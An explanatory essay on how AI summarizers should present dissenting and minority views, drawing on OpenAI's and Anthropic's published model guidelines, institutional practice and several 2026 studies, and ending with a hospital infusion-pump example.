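OpenAI and Anthropic publish instructions that bear on whether a model should present a minority view. The October 2025 Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, distinguishes factual questions from moral ones (OpenAI, 2025). A model asked whether the Earth is flat should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. It should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality" when no valid opposing view exists.

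For topics with several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones, give the best arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This combines two of the four rules but sets no priority between them. In the dam example, the two engineers' view has 10% acceptance and, according to the reviewer, 45% of the evidential support. A model could therefore follow the instruction and give the seepage anywhere from 24 to 108 words.

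According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the Spec in December 2025, mainly to add principles for teenage users, and again in August 2026. The second update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes mention no change to the rule on dividing attention.

Under Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should by default offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral terms and avoid volunteering opinions on divisive political issues. It should also be able to make the best case for a view it does not hold, in terms its supporters would accept. This reticence mainly applies where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, as with the ethics of abortion. The constitution explicitly rules out false balance, and where the evidence is clear, as with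 the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so. Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained its models on character traits that include discussing politics "as objectively and fairly as possible".

Both companies illustrate their rules with easy cases. The dam is harder because the question is factual but the evidence is incomplete, and the engineers disagree about whether that evidence is clear. Seventeen would probably call the dam's safety settled. A model that accepted their judgment could state it plainly and mention the seepage briefly, while one that considered the evidence ambiguous would present both views at length. Neither company's instructions determine whether the evidence is clear or ambiguous.

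The instructions also mostly concern a model that answers from its own knowledge, whereas a summarizer has to report what particular people said. If 40% of the respondents to a consultation believe something false, an accurate summary has to include that, even if the model adds that they are wrong. It is also unclear whether a "significant" view means one that is common among the sources in the file or among experts everywhere. The two engineers are a small minority on their panel, but most specialists in seepage might agree with them.

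A customer's instructions may matter more than these defaults. OpenAI lets developers and users override its default of objectivity, although it does not let outside developers introduce biases or omissions into ChatGPT itself that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. A contractor could therefore build a tool for a ministry that prompts the model only for common themes, and the model would be unlikely to look for dissent.

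Models do not always follow their written rules. Anthropic says it uses Claude's constitution to create training data and rank possible responses, but acknowledges that Claude's behavior may depart from it. In tests across the whole Model Spec, OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates cover everything from tone to safety, so they are weak evidence of how accurately a model divides a summary between majority and minority views.

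## Rules for AI summaries drawn from the institutions, and how they have been tested

The published instructions for ChatGPT and Claude give a summarizer a lot of discretion when its sources disagree. Agencies, courts and expert panels have more specific rules, and the failures of those rules suggest a few additional ones. The table compares these institutions with an AI system that receives a set of statements and a plain request to summarize them.

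| | US intelligence estimate | US Supreme Court | Climate panel | EU medicines committee | AI summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the dissent? | The dissenting agency | The dissenting justice | Chapter authors for scientists, governments for themselves | The dissenting members | The model, in its own words |
| Who can remove it? | The council that manages the estimate | Only the dissenter | Lead authors, if it lacks significant support | Only the dissenters | The model, or anyone who edits its prompt or output |
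| Where does it appear? | Footnote, text box or annex | With the majority's opinion | Chapters, or footnotes for governments | Appendix | Anywhere or nowhere |
| Does the reader get a count? | Yes, of agencies | Yes, with names | Only of objecting governments | Yes, in the minutes | Often just "some" or "many" |
| Must the majority reply? | No | No, but it often does | Authors reply to reviewers' comments | No | No |
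| Does it reach the next summary? | In 2002, less of it each time | Names only | Governments' footnotes do, scientists' views often do not | Not the public ones | No rule |

All four institutions let at least some dissenters put their own words on the record, but none has a rule that reliably ensures those words appear in the shortest version. Most people read that version, and AI systems now often write texts of that kind.

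### Where the comparison breaks down

A court has a few known members who answer the same question, sign their opinions and have reputations to lose. Dissenting takes a judge time and annoys her colleagues, so readers can infer that she thought it worth the trouble. But an AI agent can write a dissent on any question in seconds, and an organized group can submit 500 copies of one letter.

Printing every dissent also works for nine justices but not for the 11,383 people who answered Canada's consultation. Someone has to group similar objections first, and careless grouping can hide an important one, such as the objection that the bridge on the bus route is weak.

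Justices vote on the question they have to decide, but a summary often draws on documents written for some other purpose. If six of ten inspection reports do not mention a dam's foundation, a summarizer should count those six as taking no position on it, not as votes that it is sound. Justices can also read the majority's draft and object to it, whereas most people never see how an AI system summarized their words.

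Human editors tend to write the one-page version from the ten-page version because rereading everything takes too long. A model can quickly reread the original statements for each version, so it doesn't have to repeat an earlier summarizer's omissions.

### Six rules

With these differences in mind, the record of the institutions suggests six rules:

1. Collect each source's position and reasons before the sources discuss the question.
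2. Let each dissent stand in its holder's own words, with a link to the full statement. Judges and members of the medicines committee already write their own dissents.
3. Give the number of sources on each side, and state which of them rely on the same evidence. Nearly everything the agencies knew about Iraq's mobile laboratories came from one man.
4. Put a dissent in the first paragraph if it would change the decision were it correct. The State Department's objection about uranium ended up about 60 pages from the claim it disputed.
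5. State what evidence would settle the disagreement, or explain that none would because it concerns values.
6. Carry the dissent into every shorter version, down to the single line.

The list does not include a duty to reply to dissents, although the majority's replies make Supreme Court dissents easier to judge. A model that wrote the majority's reply would be inventing an argument for people who had not made it. The model can instead quote a reply from the sources, or note that nobody answered the objection.

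Researchers have tested parts of these rules on AI systems, but nobody appears to have tested all six together.

### A general request for balance

It would be simpler to tell a model to be balanced. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConflictScore*, which they named after their measure of how a text handles conflicting sources. A model splits the text into single claims and compares each claim with each source, which it labels as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of claims in conflict, so lower is better:

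ConflictScore-Count = claims in conflict / all claims

A second score, ConflictScore-Ratio, measures how lopsided the conflicts are. It is the share of contradicting sources among those that support or contradict a claim, averaged over all claims.

Suppose a summary of the ten engineers' reports makes two claims, "The dam will hold" and "The reservoir is full." Eight reports support the first claim and two contradict it, while all ten support the second. The count score is 1/2 = 0.5 and the ratio score is (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1. A source counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim. All ten reports could therefore count as supporting a sentence such as "The dam will probably hold, but seepage could cause a failure," and none as contradicting it.

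The researchers tested three models on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They gave the models conflicting web pages and asked for a three-paragraph report on each question. The table shows the count scores.

| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief request to hedge and consider all sides | Detailed rules on hedging and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
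| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims were in conflict regardless of the prompt, and the detailed rules made Qwen's reports worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that the measure is partly responsible. Under the detailed prompt, models had to attribute information to its sources, which can turn one hedged claim into two, such as "Eight engineers expect the dam to hold" and "Two expect it to fail." If the labeling model compares only the positions in the claims, it will mark both as in conflict. The score then rises even though the reader has learned more, while a summary that never mentions the dam's safety could score 0, the best possible result.

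The experiment is therefore weak evidence that asking for balance fails, and better evidence that an organization shouldn't rely on this score to compare summaries that attribute views to particular sources. None of the three models was among the leading ones of late 2026, which may respond better to such prompts.

The measure was more useful for finding problems. In another experiment, models answered two-option questions about common misconceptions after reading web pages. They then received a list of the conflicts in their answers and tried again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% with only a prompt to weigh the evidence carefully. The other three models gained 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points more from the list than from the prompt.

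On the questions with conflicts, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 correct answers to wrong ones. Such a check can hurt a correct minority. In one error from the experiment, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing was illegal.

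### Positions before discussion

The rule about collecting positions first has the most support from AI experiments. When panels of agents debated math problems, they often gave a wrong final answer even though at least one agent's first answer was correct.

Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) noticed something similar while building *pAI/MSc*, a multi-agent system that drafts papers on machine learning theory. When the agents working on theory and those working on experiments shared too much too early, they adopted the same framing and blind spots. The developers now let the two groups exchange information only at set points. They offer this as a lesson from building the system, not an experimental result. At the planning stage, three other agents with competing goals debate the project, and the system has to state their disagreements openly and resolve them.

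### The dissenter's own words

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that rewrote a person's dissent and posted it as its own, which is close to the opposite of the second rule.

The researchers put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of four, who used text chat to discuss whom to promote and which contractor to hire. Three members of each group played seniors, and the fourth played a junior whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. Each group did one task without AI and the other with it.

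In half the groups, GPT-4o posted an argument against the majority after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it paraphrased and mixed in with its own arguments. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell that some of the AI's arguments came from a person.

The private channel made juniors feel less safe to disagree, although the researchers had expected it to make them feel safer. On a seven-point scale, juniors' ratings of their safety averaged 4.25 without AI, 4.08 with only the AI's own arguments and 3.17 with the channel. Their satisfaction with the group's decision averaged 5.08 with the AI's own arguments and 3.25 with the channel. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior complained that the AI "conveyed my idea too formally". Overall, the groups' decisions matched the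 seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

Only 12 juniors used the channel, and they were playing a role. The channel also combined anonymity, paraphrasing, delay and a false author, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the damage. The seniors' comments suggest it was the false author. If that is right, a summarizer can withhold a dissenter's name but should make clear that a person holds the view. It should also let her decide how much else to reveal, because a description like "an engineer who inspected the east side" identifies her to anyone who knows the team.

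A link to the full statement helps readers check a quotation or paraphrase only if it leads to the right evidence. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier audit of AI research tools in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. They blame search methods that find texts on the right subject without checking which side those texts support. They propose measuring how many of a report's claims link to evidence, whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the report shows contradictions, and how much work it takes to check. Others have yet to test this proposal.

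Direct quotations are easier to verify than paraphrases because an ordinary program can confirm that the words appear in the source. Someone still has to check that each quotation is not misleading out of context.

### Counting before writing

A system can also combine the sources' positions before a language model writes anything. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tried this with film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. They used belief merging, a method from logic for combining sets of beliefs that contradict each other.

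A model first reads each review and records the critic's opinion of seven aspects of the film, such as its plot, script and pacing, as a number from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). The system then considers all 2⁷ = 128 possible verdicts on the film, each of which rates every aspect as either 0 or 1. For each verdict, it adds up the differences between the verdict's ratings and those of all the critics, then picks the verdict with the smallest total. A language model turns this verdict into sentences and then into a summary.

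The researchers present this as a compromise that avoids "collapsing disagreement through majority voting". But in the procedure they describe, nothing links one aspect to another, so the system can minimize the total distance by choosing the best rating for each aspect separately. If n critics rate the script and their scores add up to S, then

distance if the verdict is "good" = n − S

distance if the verdict is "bad" = S

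"Good" wins when S is more than n/2, that is, when the average score is above 0.5. If every critic's score is 0 or 1, this is a majority vote on each aspect. Intermediate scores make it a vote weighted by strength of feeling. For example, if six critics give the script 0.4 and four give it 1, the average is 0.64 and the verdict is "good", although most critics scored it below 0.5.

The result would differ from separate votes if the researchers added a constraint, such as a rule that a film with a bad plot and a bad script cannot be a success overall. The general method allows such constraints, but the procedure for films does not include any.

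This rule discards the dissent before the language model starts to write. If 50 critics like a script and 44 dislike it, the model receives the same verdict, "good", as if all 94 had liked it. In the dam example, the merged verdict would be that the dam will hold.

Even so, the summaries did well on the researchers' measures. GPT-4.1 rated them from 0 to 10 on how clearly they expressed disagreements among reviewers. Compared with working directly from the reviews, merging raised the average rating from 1.2 to 6.4 for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, but lowered it from 6.7 to 5.1 for GPT-5.

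The small model may have gained mainly because its task became easier. In the paper's example, it responded to the full set of reviews with computer code instead of a summary. The judge may also have mistaken contrasts between aspects of a film for disagreements between critics. One of the merged summaries begins, "Despite strong performances and striking visuals, the movie falls short". A reader would learn that the film has good and bad features, but not that any critics disagreed.

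Giving the language model the counts ("script: 50 positive, 44 negative") would keep the advantage of a separate counting step without hiding the split. Aghaebe and colleagues describe a similar method from 2025, in which models extract how common each opinion is before writing the summary. The method could improve larger models' coverage of minority opinions, but it worked less consistently with smaller models, which sometimes had trouble extracting the numbers.

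These methods count opinions but do not check whether sources share evidence. Nobody appears to have tested how well AI summarizers detect when two reports rely on the same dataset.

### Deciding which dissent matters

A summary cannot put every dissent in its first paragraph, so the summarizer has to choose which ones to put there. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, had one model judge the strength of conflicting opinions before another summarized them. They worked on meta-reviews, which combine several peer reviewers' opinions of a scientific paper. In the dataset, the reviews of 54% of papers included both positive and negative opinions about novelty.

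GPT-4o-mini rated each opinion from 1 to 5 on how specific, rational, well justified and plausible it was. The system rescaled these ratings to 0–1 and averaged them. When reviewers disagreed about an aspect of the paper, the system reduced the weight of opinions that averaged below 0.5. It then multiplied each weight by a score for the quality of the whole review and passed the weighted opinions to the model that wrote the meta-review.

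Two people rated the meta-reviews of 104 papers from 1 to 5. The method averaged 4.56 for recognizing the reviewers' disagreement and 4.21 for resolving it. The next best averages were 3.64 and 3.08. Organizing opinions by topic and strength before writing seems to help a good deal, at least with peer reviews.

The weighting formula has an odd effect on a lone weak opinion. An opinion below the threshold gets the weight

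1 / (1 + e^(−5(1 − δ)))

where δ is its shortfall from the threshold divided by the largest shortfall on the same aspect. The weakest opinion always has δ = 1, which gives a weight of 0.5. If only one opinion falls short, it is automatically the weakest and loses half its weight, however small its shortfall. Suppose a reviewer's objection gets ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 2, which average 0.44 after rescaling. Its weight is 0.5, but one more point on the last rating would have given it the full weight of 1.

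However, the formula never reduces an opinion's weight to zero, and only a low score for the whole review can push that weight below one half.

Wang and colleagues warn that the method could underemphasize a minority opinion that identifies an important flaw. They did not measure how often the weighting preserved a correct opinion held by only one reviewer. A badly argued objection may also be easy to check and very harmful to ignore. The rule about the first paragraph therefore depends on the consequences if the dissent were correct, which a model can assess only if its input shows what the reader has to decide.

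### What would settle the matter

*Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), uses language models to find where a disagreement starts. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI and its risks from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, along with the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. For pairs of speakers who disagreed, they looked for conflicting premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the roots were resolved.

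OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labor market will recover without government action, and future evidence could help settle both questions. It could not settle their disagreement about how much instability to accept for the sake of progress. In another pair, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute that people feel less lonely after talking to an AI companion, but he doubts that companionship with a machine is the good they are looking for, so another survey of loneliness would not change his mind.

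Sorting statements into "for" and "against" can also make compatible views look opposed. An optimist who expects AI to comfort lonely adults and a pessimist who worries about its effect on teenagers could both be right. The models compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI's effect on human relationships and labeled only 26% of the pairs as contradictory, compared with 82% for existential risk.

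The method has to fill in premises that speakers leave out. Speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76% of the conclusions, and values were the type most often left unstated. A summarizer that supplies a missing premise is guessing what someone thinks, so it should label the guess or ask the person. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. The study did not test whether mapping disagreements this way improves decisions.

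### Shorter versions that change the decision

A dissent that matters should affect the decision in the same way each time the text is shortened. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied seniors and juniors, measured something similar in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They collected 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from large American companies and had models shorten each to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length.

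Two other models then read either the full text or the bullet points and judged whether the news was bad, neutral or good for the company's stock. The table shows how often the judgment changed.

| What the deciding models read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| One model's summary, plain request | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' summaries, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
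| One model's summary, told to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The prompt for merging summaries included the instruction "Do not take a majority vote across views". Where the summaries differed, the model was supposed to use cautious wording or keep both perspectives. Merging reduced the number of changed judgments, but the researchers did not separately test the instruction against majority voting. They also merged only two summaries at a time, so there was no majority when the summaries disagreed. The result therefore supports using a second summary more than it supports the ban on voting.

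For filings, telling a single model to keep the context of each point worked better than merging. Plain summaries tended to keep the headline results and drop the facts that qualified them, such as comparisons, caveats and offsetting news. These qualifying facts made up 25% of the filings but only 9% of the summaries. When the researchers added some of them back to summaries that had changed the judgment, the original judgment returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added back other omitted facts.

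On one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's managers said they could not yet quantify the opportunity from the Golden Dome missile defense program. One summary called the program and munitions "the main new upside", and a deciding model changed its judgment from neutral to good. The other summary kept the qualification, and the judgment stayed neutral. A minority view can become less persuasive in the same way when a summarizer keeps its conclusion but drops the evidence for it.

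Longer summaries helped less than one might expect. In a smaller test, the researchers allowed between 5 and 40 bullet points, and even the longest summaries changed far more judgments than rereading did. In early trials, an agent allowed to edit the summaries tended to damage the context, so in the final method it could only choose a summary, not change it. That result gives some support to copying a dissent whole into each shorter version instead of rewriting it.

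This study tests the last rule only indirectly, because the conflicts were between good and bad news in one company's text rather than between people, and models made all the judgments. The rule about the first paragraph has even less support. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI-written text biased readers toward what came first and changed what they chose to buy, but nobody appears to have tested whether moving a dissent to the top of an AI summary leads to better decisions.

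### Ten reviewers and a new pump

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to replace its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. It asks ten reviewers to each write an opinion before reading the others'.

Seven reviewers recommend buying the new pump now because it should reduce dosing errors. Five rely on the manufacturer's trial, in which errors fell by half, and the other two each rely on experience in their own hospital. Three reviewers recommend waiting. Two cite the same log from one hospital, where the pump shut down 400 times on a low battery, six times without an alarm. The third found in her own study that nurses took longer to set a dose.

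Waiting three months would cost 50,000, and recalling faulty pumps after the purchase would cost 1 million. If the delay is long enough to find and avoid a fault, waiting is worthwhile once the chance of a recall reaches 5%.

A careless summary might read:

> Reviewers were broadly positive about the new pump, which should reduce dosing errors. Some raised concerns about reliability and ease of use.

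The next version would be "Reviewers support the new pump." Both versions are defensible descriptions of the majority, but the director could not learn from reading either one that someone had recorded a silent alarm.

A summary that follows the rules might read:

> Seven of ten reviewers recommend buying the pump now, and three recommend waiting. One objection could change the decision. Reviewer C writes, "In 6 of 400 low-battery shutdowns, no alarm sounded" (link to review C, page 2). Reviewer F cites the same log, so the two objections rest on one source. No other reviewer discusses the alarm. The seven supporters expect fewer dosing errors. Five rely on the manufacturer's trial, in which errors fell by half, and two on separate experience in their own hospitals. Reviewer H would wait because "nurses in my study took a third longer to set a dose" (link to review H, page 4). Testing 200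 low-battery shutdowns would show whether the alarm fails as often as it did in the log. It is up to the hospital to decide how much extra nursing time is acceptable.

The test size is based on the log. If the alarm fails in 1.5% of shutdowns, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 shutdowns is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is below 1.5%.

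The summary also shows the director that the dispute is closer than the seven-to-three vote suggests, because the supporters have three separate sources of evidence and the dissenters have two. The sides are not necessarily equal, since a large trial may deserve more weight than a single log. The director can also see that the seven votes for the pump should not be counted as seven opinions that its alarm works.

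The single-line version can still include the split, the main objection and a way to check it:

> Seven of ten reviewers support the new pump and three would wait. Two of those three would wait because one hospital's log shows the pump's alarm failing when the battery is low, which a quick test could check.

The longer version takes 32 words instead of five, but it links to the log. A director who follows the link and finds that the log describes an older model of the pump can drop the objection without running the test.
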